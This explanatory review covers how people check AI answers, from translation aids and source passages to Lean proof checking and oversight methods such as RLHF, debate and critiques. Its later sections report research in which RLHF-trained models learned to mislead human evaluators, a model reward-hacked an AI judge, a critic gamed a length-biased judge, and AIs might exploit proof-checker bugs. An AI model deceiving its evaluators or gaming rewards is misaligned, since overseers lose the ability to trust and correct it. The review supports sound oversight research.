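People readily look things up when they have no AI answer. In the medical experiment, participants without AI searched the web for 92.9% of questions, compared with 19.1% for those who saw plain AI answers. The AI answers included links, but participants opened one for only about a third of the answers, even though they said they had based roughly two thirds of their final answers on reading the sources. One participant assumed an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it.

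These people were taking part in a study about finding correct answers, whereas customers who ask an airline's chatbot about a booking, or employees who ask a company assistant about leave, mainly want to finish a task. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research relevant to such organisation-backed advisers and found few direct studies of them in real use. Most experiments record whether people relied on an answer, but few record whether they doubted or tried to check it. An organisation may also weaken its disclaimer by advertising the adviser as reliable, since customers may then assume that someone has already checked the answers.

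A disclaimer may not protect an organisation from liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Lawyers still miss invented citations even though they have a professional duty to check them. A public database that the review cites listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026.

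The review finds more promise in making AI answers easier to check. Sources help by putting the evidence one click away, which is consistent with their better results in the Theta experiment. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

Warnings about specific weaknesses also look more promising than general ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Such warnings reduce wasted checks. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a warning appears only on the 200 riskiest, which contain 55% of the errors, a reader who checks those 200 will find an error about once in every seven checks. With the general warning in the earlier example, the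 extra checks found an error about once in every 18.

An organisation could produce warnings like this by checking a sample of its adviser's answers and finding which subjects it gets wrong most often. It is not yet clear how readers would respond, because none of the studies in the review compared riskier subjects with safer ones in the same experiment.

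## Is it better to give readers something to compare than a verdict?

Highlights, confidence scores and most explanations give the reader a judgement of the answer. A reader who cannot check the answer usually cannot check that judgement either. Designers can instead put something readable beside the answer, such as a passage from the source, and let the reader look for differences.

Translation is an especially clear case for comparing the two approaches. Someone who has their English message translated into Spanish knows exactly what the Spanish should mean. But if they don't know Spanish, they can't tell whether the translation is accurate, however much they know about the subject.

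### Four aids for a Spanish translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited 73 fluent English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. The participants imagined passing on official COVID-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 sentences, they saw the English original and a Spanish translation, and decided whether the translation was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person. Five bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten unsafe. Most of the unsafe ones contained a planted error that changed, dropped or added something important.

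Participants first decided without help, then decided again after seeing one of four aids. One group saw coloured highlights on words that an error-detection program had marked as minor, major or critical errors. Another read a short assessment of the translation by Llama 3 70B, an open language model. A third saw a back-translation, the Spanish text translated back into English by Google Translate. The fourth saw a table of questions and answers.

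To make the table, Llama 3 split the English sentence into separate facts and wrote questions about them. It answered the questions once from the English original and once from the back-translation. The interface showed the two answers side by side, in orange if they were the same or nearly the same and in blue if they differed.

Suppose the original is "Some patients have very mild symptoms, similar to a cold", and the Spanish has "muy graves" (very severe) where it should have "muy leves" (very mild). The table would look like this:

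| Question | Answer from the English original | Answer from the Spanish, translated back | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of symptoms do some patients have? | Very mild symptoms | Very severe symptoms | Blue |
| What are the symptoms similar to? | A cold | A cold | Orange |

The reader can, without knowing any Spanish, see that "mild" has become "severe" and judge how much that matters. One participant said the colours helped with differences of this kind.

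The next table gives the results. The last two columns, sensitivity and leaning, are calculated from the published rates.

| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Good translations accepted | Bad translations accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Leaning (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 45.4% | 0.80 | −0.28 |
| Model's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 31.9% | 1.02 | −0.04 |
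| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 37.8% | 1.17 | −0.27 |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 31.3% | 1.52 | −0.27 |

Before seeing any aid, the four groups together accepted 73.3% of good translations and 49.1% of bad ones, which gives a d′ of 0.64 and a c of −0.30. With back-translation or the question table, people accepted more good translations and fewer bad ones, while their overall willingness to accept translations hardly changed. Few of the aids in earlier sections had this effect.

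The group that saw the question table had the best final score, but it was also the most accurate beforehand. Back-translation improved accuracy by 11.3 points and the table by 10.6, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. With 18 people in each group after one exclusion, the experiment gives good evidence that the table works better than highlights but little evidence that it works better than plain back-translation. The table is also harder to produce, because it needs a language model in addition to a back-translation.

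The difference between a verdict and a comparison is clearer in how people changed their minds. After reading the model's explanation, people corrected 51% of their wrong first decisions but also abandoned 21% of their right ones. With the question table, they corrected 55% and abandoned 12%. With back-translation, they corrected 47% and abandoned 12%.

The table gives readers a small verdict as well as answers to compare, because a program matches the wording of the answers and colours them accordingly. One participant reported rechecking a phrase whenever the answer was blue. Ki and colleagues did not test a version without colours, which would show how much people gained from the answers alone.

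### Why the highlights failed

The highlights marked Spanish words, which the participants could not read. One participant called the highlights useless because they did not indicate what the marked words meant. People could see the number and colours of the highlights, but they could not tell whether a marked word was a harmless synonym or a wrong dose. They corrected only 36% of their wrong first decisions. When the program found nothing, the screen displayed a message that the AI had not detected any errors, which they could not check either.

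This experiment is therefore a poor test of highlights in general. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested highlights on text that people could read. The 45 participants listened to French sentences, read English translations and chose which sentences to send to a professional translator. They lost points for each request and for each important error they missed. Highlights on the English text improved accuracy, but the program that made them had access to a correct English version, which a real product would not have.

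The highlights also encouraged over-reliance, and people who had them learned less about where the system tended to fail. Another group saw the system's French transcript of the speech, which could reveal misheard words, and learned more. But each group had only 15 people, and a transcript helps only people who know some French. Participants with basic French did not learn to pick out the faulty sentences and tended to request more translations as the task went on.

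The explanations in the experiment by Ki and colleagues also differed from most of those in earlier sections because the researchers told Llama 3 to evaluate the translation, not to argue that it was right. People who read its assessments became less willing to accept translations and accepted only 31.9% of the bad ones, about the same as with the question table. A verdict can thus help readers catch errors if the model is told to check for them. On the good translations, though, people with explanations did worse than those with any other aid.

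Participants' ratings of the aids did not reflect these differences. They rated explanations, back-translation and question tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5.

### Both texts have to be readable

People also try to compare texts when they can read only one of them. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item by working out where in the museum she had been. For each of four places, they saw her Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation and chose the matching picture from two. The second and third translations contained errors.

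This is the reverse of the neighbour's situation and closer to reading a chatbot's answer, because visitors could easily read the translation but not the Spanish original that would have shown whether it was right. One message, "Había varias pantallas chicas" ("There were several small screens"), was translated as "There were several girls in glasses", and the wrong picture showed an audience watching a girl with glasses on a large screen. When errors were misleading like this one, visitors with no Spanish or only some chose the right picture less often, while those with good Spanish did as well as usual.

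Visitors with no Spanish did not rate any kind of faulty translation significantly lower than the correct ones, even when the errors were visible in the English, as in "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol". Only 63 visitors had no Spanish, and the researchers divided them among three kinds of error, so some may have noticed errors without producing a significant difference. Still, people who spoke only English had noticed such errors in a pretest of the materials.

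After every choice, visitors learned whether they had picked the right picture. Those who had encountered misleading errors were more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English, but this did not help visitors who lacked good Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that many visitors relied on the translations because they had no way to assess them and no alternative, rather than because they believed them. Back-translation and the question table give readers a way to assess a translation by letting them compare two English texts instead of comparing Spanish with English.

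### Physicians and back-translation

An older experiment suggests that back-translation can help physicians catch dangerous errors without improving their decisions overall. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), 65 physicians who knew no Chinese read 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions, along with Chinese translations by Google Translate. They decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, first without help and then with either a back-translation or a label rating its quality in one of three categories, from keeping the meaning to losing significant parts of it.

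The researchers scored each decision by the physician's confidence, adding points for right decisions and subtracting them for wrong ones. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels and from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. The second increase could easily be due to chance.

Physicians caught the most harmful errors much more often with a back-translation than with a quality label. One sentence told the patient how often to take two antibiotics, and three bilingual physicians had judged its translation highly risky. Of the physicians with a back-translation, 94% correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those with a quality label. For "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", the figures were 91% and 37%. The difference was partly due to mistakes in the labels, because the program had put two of the nine riskiest translations in its best category.

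Physicians given quality labels did better on the good translations than those given back-translations. Back-translation may therefore have made physicians stricter, either in addition to or instead of making them better at telling good translations from bad. The published averages are not enough to separate these two effects.

Back-translation can lead people to reject good translations because the second translation may introduce an error of its own. In the museum's "pantallas chicas", for example, "chicas" can mean either "small" or "girls". Someone whose "several small screens" was translated correctly into Spanish might get back "several girls in glasses" and reject the translation. The second translation can also hide an error. If the Chinese is garbled, the program may recover the intended meaning and produce sensible English, but the patient will still receive the garbled Chinese.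 The question table has both weaknesses because half of its answers come from a back-translation.

These problems were probably smaller in the experiment by Ki and colleagues. The researchers started with good Spanish translations and added specific errors, and the back-translations scored well on an automatic quality check. Google's 2023 Chinese translations of medical text were harder material. A question table can expose something missing from the translation, but it may also overlook something the translator added, because its questions come from the original.

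Dangerous translations are also much rarer in ordinary use than in these experiments. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 2% of discharge sentences translated into Spanish, and 8% of those translated into Chinese, risked significant harm. At the Spanish rate, 1,000 sentences would contain about 20 dangerous ones. If readers accepted translations at the rates Ki and colleagues measured, those with no aid would catch ten of the 20 and send about 260 good sentences for unnecessary review. Those with a question table would catch about 14 and send about 150. General warnings usually help readers catch more errors but make them reject more right answers, whereas the table would help with both.

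### Documents, passages or an explanation?

A reader who gets an answer in their own language can compare it with the document it came from. Irons and colleagues, whose deliberately falsified answers were discussed in the first section, tested how much of the document people need to see. Their 162 participants checked 15 facts that a model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The facts included each study's location, the technology it used and its main finding.

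One group had the full article. Another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to BM25, a standard search formula that scores text by the words it shares with a query. The third group had an explanation written by a language model and could not see the article.

The researchers report how often people accepted an answer and how often their judgement was correct. Since an average of 30% of the answers were wrong, these two figures are enough to work out how many wrong answers people accepted. If H is the share of right answers accepted and F the share of wrong ones, then

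accepted = 0.7 × H + 0.3 × F

correct = 0.7 × H + 0.3 × (1 − F)

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

F = (accepted − correct + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the group with explanations, F is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%. The last four rows of the table are calculated this way.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
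| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Leaning (c) | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.15 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy and were about equally confident. But the group with explanations accepted about three times as many wrong answers as the group with passages. About one in five of the answers accepted by the explanation group was wrong, compared with one in eleven for the passage group.

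Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people separate right answers from wrong ones, was nearly the same in all three groups, so passages do not seem to have improved this ability more than explanations did. People with passages were much less willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. The d′ estimate for explanations is rough, because d′ becomes unreliable when people accept almost every right answer. But the figures fit a large change in people's willingness to accept answers far better than a large change in their ability to tell right from wrong.

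Which aid is better therefore depends on what happens to rejected answers. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 facts right. At these rates, readers with explanations would accept about 30 of the 50 errors and reject 18 right answers, while readers with passages would accept ten errors and reject about 150 right answers. Readers with passages would reject between six and seven more right answers for each extra error they caught. If rejecting a fact only means that someone looks at the full article, each rejection adds a minute or so of reading, which seems reasonable for a medical database.

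### An explanation introduced as a check

The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people. The researchers told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not it was, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The explanations in fact came from GPT-OSS 20B, which had also extracted the answers.

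People who believe that an independent checker has approved an answer have a fairly good reason to accept it. The 60% figure therefore shows what can happen when software presents an argument for an answer as an assessment of it, but not that people would accept as many errors from a model that had really looked for them. The lower figure for the translation assessments suggests that they might accept fewer.

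Even with these instructions, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The researchers kept those explanations, which may account for some of the 40% of errors that this group caught. People may therefore have caught less than 40% of the errors that the model defended.

People given explanations also trusted the AI that had extracted the facts more. Their trust averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people given the full article and 4.3 for those given passages. People who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its answers. The three groups trusted the supporting material about equally, and that trust had almost no connection with how many answers people accepted.

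### When passages leave something out

Passages worked well for simple facts. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada, and readers could correct it from a paragraph that mentioned Scotland. For the study's location and technology, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups.

Other answers summarised several parts of an article or listed several items. One article reported that putting out food for predators cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. The false version claimed a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. To reject it, a reader has to find the real figures or be fairly sure that the false ones appear nowhere in the article, and three paragraphs may not be enough to do either.

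On these harder answers, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People with passages accepted fewer of the harder answers than people with the full article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people with passages may have preferred to reject an answer when the passages were not enough to check it. This would help explain why they rejected 16% of right answers overall, while people with the article rejected 9%.

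The search method may add to the difficulty. It looks for paragraphs that share words with the model's answer, so a wrong answer can direct the search to the wrong part of the article. A reader who finds no support in three paragraphs cannot tell whether the answer is false or the evidence is elsewhere in the article. Designers could reduce this problem by letting readers open the full article from the passage, an option the experiment did not include.

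The experiment also made checking easier than it usually is. Each article was the right one and contained the answer, and the researchers excluded articles for which people had not opened enough of the supporting material. On an ordinary chatbot, a citation can raise trust even though hardly anyone opens it. Some experiments with online research have found that people who look for evidence can become more confident in a wrong answer. Passages can help only if people read them and the software has chosen a reliable source.

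### A proof that nobody has to follow

In mathematics, a verdict can be better than giving readers something to compare. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called a kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The programs in earlier sections, by contrast, estimate how likely a statement is to be wrong.

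On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a function closely connected with prime numbers equals zero. It states that all these points have a real part of exactly ½, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof has 17 million lines, so reading it at one line per second without stopping would take more than six months.

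The mathematicians who checked it did not have to read it all. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved in the code was exactly the vetted statement.
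4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged many of these checks. They covered all 175,187 files and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof. The axiom check matters because anyone could "prove" the hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom.

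People who do not understand the proof can therefore be confident that the theorem is true, provided they trust the checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in the number of bugs found in Lean's checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen an AI do this without being asked.

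Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, including con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, points out that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. A second version, written in the programming language Rust, guards against this because the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both. With several checkers, an error would go unnoticed only if it got past all of them in the same way.

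### Is it the right theorem?

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a formal statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one people intended. Even after Lean has checked millions of lines, people still have to compare the formal statement with the mathematical claim in ordinary language.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this comparison was manageable. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two short files contain the entire claim and the other 175,185 contain the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a journal article about work on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, had described the formal statement more than a year before the proof. Neither Alpöge nor Claude could have made the problem easier by rewording it, because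 the tools compared their theorem with Mathlib's version.

Small mistakes in a formal statement are easy to miss. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The attempt allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, since it may have a valid proof that someone then mistakes for a proof of the full theorem.

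Readers can also overestimate what a proof covers even when nobody has made a mistake. Xena looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In one paper, on a conjecture that had been open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary. Someone who read "checked in Lean" and looked no further would have believed that a machine had verified the main result.

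Some statements are too long to compare easily. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. An AI company has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of some of the most complicated groups. In such cases, people no longer need to follow the proof, but they still have to read a lot to know what it proves.

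Most mathematicians cannot read Lean fluently, and most other people cannot read it at all, so they rely on the experts who compared the statements and ran the checkers. The experts' verdict is unusually trustworthy because anyone with the skill and a large enough computer can repeat the checks, and many people did.

Most text has no formal checker. To check in Lean that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods, someone would have to write down facts about digestion, treatment and nutrition as axioms. Lean could then confirm that the advice followed from the axioms, but not that the axioms were true. If they included the mistaken idea that fat is harmful to everyone with cancer, Lean would accept a proof of the wrong advice.

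## What does this mean for human oversight of language models?

Organisations use human judgement of AI-generated text at two points. During training, people rate the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds they rate highly. Once the model is in use, someone approves or rejects its outputs before they take effect, as an editor does with a draft. A mistaken rating can teach the model to make more errors of the same kind, whereas a mistaken approval lets through a single error.

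Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise a model that knows more than they do. Many of these methods use a second AI, or another copy of the same model, to help people judge its output.

### How an unseen error earns a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people rating a sample of a model's answers. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because having people rate every answer would cost too much. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the raters miss an error, no later step in this process will catch it.

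As in the first section, p is the share of right answers, and H and F are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. Then

average approval = p × H + (1 − p) × F

Suppose a reader accepts 75% of a model's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, the reader will approve of 65% of its answers on average. If the model improved to being right 60% of the time, approval would rise to 67%. If it stayed at 50% but its wrong answers became more convincing, so that the reader accepted 65% of them, approval would rise to 70%. Training that aims only at approval would therefore favour the second change. And if raters accept some kind of error as often as they accept right answers, correcting that error would not raise approval at all.

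Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this happens with ordinary training methods in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and one based on votes from a public comparison site. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

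Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students then judged answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten.

| | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, reward from public votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
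| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by more than overall approval did, so acceptance of right answers must have risen by less, or fallen. The evaluators had therefore become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. This inference is approximate because the acceptance figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators were trying at least as hard as before. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

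Before training, the question-answering model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Training removed many such contradictions, one of the few clues that had helped readers in the Theta experiment. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

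These were small models from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The evaluators also had little time, and might have found many of the errors with an hour per question. But the mechanism does not depend on model size.

In a more recent study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge instead of human raters. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model deciding whether each solution was right. The trained model's reward kept rising, but after an early peak its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. The researchers could detect this because the problems had known answers. A developer training a model to summarise long documents or do open-ended research would see only the rising reward.

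### Can people beat simple deference?

A person who oversees a model in use often knows that it is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation in two experiments, which tested whether people who question or research a model's answers do any better than people who simply copy them. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, but the comparison is still useful.

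In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. Participants gave a first answer, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants were told only that it was right most of the time, and were given suggestions for cross-examining it, such as restarting the conversation to see whether it repeated the same facts. Half of the participants also read model-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

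People were right 55% of the time on their own and would have been right 75% of the time by copying the model's answers. After questioning the model, those without the opposing arguments scored 69%, significantly below 75%, while those with the arguments scored 73%, which was not significantly different from 75%. The four-point difference between the groups was not significant either, though people with the arguments did better on the questions the model had got wrong.

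Judging from the published figures, deferring to the model came out ahead because people corrected 72 of its wrong answers but rejected about 100 of its right ones. Each person had one question that the model got wrong, and people answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly. Given their overall accuracy of 71%, they must have answered about 82% of the other 576 correctly.

Even the 72 corrections overstate people's skill. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. A more consistent model would give people fewer of these chances. Offering a bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

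### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues' second study gave people more time and outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on much the same topics. Participants stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, and stated the probabilities again. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final judgement. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 that suggested what to look up. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time.

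People with the suggested questions were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. If everyone used the full 20 minutes, they spent about 1,700 hours on research and did no better than if they had copied the AI's answers. The suggestions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of those they reviewed would help a non-expert. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study, but two others did very badly.

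Researching the subject made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who confirms some of them may feel surer of the conclusion without having checked the step that is wrong. Part of the increase may also come simply from studying a subject for 20 minutes, which tends to make people feel more certain.

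This problem could affect even overseers who never see the model's answer, if they can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it says it shares human goals. The evaluator knows what the model will say, has seen it do well at many other things, and may work for a company that hopes the answer is yes.

### An earlier success, reanalysed

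A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. People who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than the model alone or people working without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that careful questioning had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on exam questions about factual subjects, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages than people who ended up with the wrong one, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On questions about reading passages, the number of messages made no detectable difference.

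Longer conversations may not have caused the errors, because people probably ask more about harder questions. But the pattern fits a much simpler strategy than cross-examination. People could answer the questions they already knew and accept the model's answer to the rest, without having to recognise a bad argument. This works as long as people know the answers to some questions that the model gets wrong, so the advantage shrinks as models become more accurate.

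### Letting two models argue

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for different answers over several rounds, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Unlike a two-sided explanation, a debate lets each side reply to the other. If training rewards the copies for winning, and exposing a lie is easier than defending it, the honest copy should have the easier task. The judge would then have to follow only the points in dispute, which might be much simpler than the whole problem.

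Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, with 68 people judging claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, with scientific sources to cite, and participants could ask questions. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, while it went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with one adviser.

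People's accuracy depended heavily on whether the single adviser argued for the truth. They were correct about 84% of the time when it did, but only 37% of the time when it argued for the false answer. With debate, they were correct 70% of the time. At these rates, a single adviser would have given people better overall accuracy than debate if it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is attractive mainly when there is a serious chance that the model is wrong or dishonest and the judge can't tell when.

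The newest large experiment used stronger debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They analysed 507 human judgements across several kinds of debate and a single-adviser condition. Judges' accuracy rose significantly in the basic debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

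The debate group's gain is less impressive than it looks because the group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had chosen participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. People who switched answers at random would also have moved up towards 50%. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 92 people, too few for its final score of 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% scored by people with one adviser.

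Carro and colleagues got higher scores by combining several people's judgements. When they weighted votes by each person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not raise accuracy any more. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that fall could be due to chance.

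An adviser that is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline. Real models give their best answer, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method with human judges that had outperformed a modern model giving its best answer.

### Critiques, or just the evidence?

A critique is simpler than a debate. A model lists what might be wrong with an answer, and the person decides whether the objections are sound. This could help someone who would never have found the error alone but can recognise it once the model points it out. But the model can also list faults that don't exist, and the person may be unable to check them.

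*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) summarises the best-known test, which evaluated OpenAI's CriticGPT. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, warns that if an assistant gives raters an answer with a persuasive explanation, they may always defer to it and so add nothing.

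Jain and colleagues looked for help that would avoid this. A fact-checking AI that searched the web correctly classified 87.7% of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, while people, by majority vote, classified 80.6% correctly. The AI also had a confidence score, based on how often repeated attempts gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where this score was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

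The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant overall gain. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a one-round debate, didn't help and was significantly worse than showing the evidence alone. With evidence and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy, making about 70 fewer errors than the AI alone, while people judged 15% of the sentences.

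In a later round, the raters had more practice and no longer gained from the evidence. The display with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate than they were when working alone. An organisation that tested its review process only once, with beginners, could be using the wrong display a few months later.

In training, a critic can help an AI judge in the same way. Kenton and colleagues added a critic that received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But in early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers had to limit critiques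 to 150 words, which also left less room for good objections. Human readers in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues had a similar bias towards long explanations.

### When the model is the better persuader

Any oversight method that relies on argument must account for how persuasive models have become. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with people in 18,978 written conversations. The AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. It was also about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to a children's charity.

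Much of the AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. When the researchers held it to human typing speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. The experiments measured changes in people's opinions and behaviour, so they don't show that the AI could convince people of any false statement. The results do make a single AI adviser look riskier. In a debate, both sides have the same skill, which should at least partly cancel out, but only if arguing for the truth gives an advantage that skill can't make up for.

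All of these methods may work less well on more capable models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study that tested oversight in four games. For the same gap in ability between overseer and model, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but success fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger.

### What European law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants and those banks use to assess people's credit. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it can make mistakes. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight measures that suit the risks and the setting.

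As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

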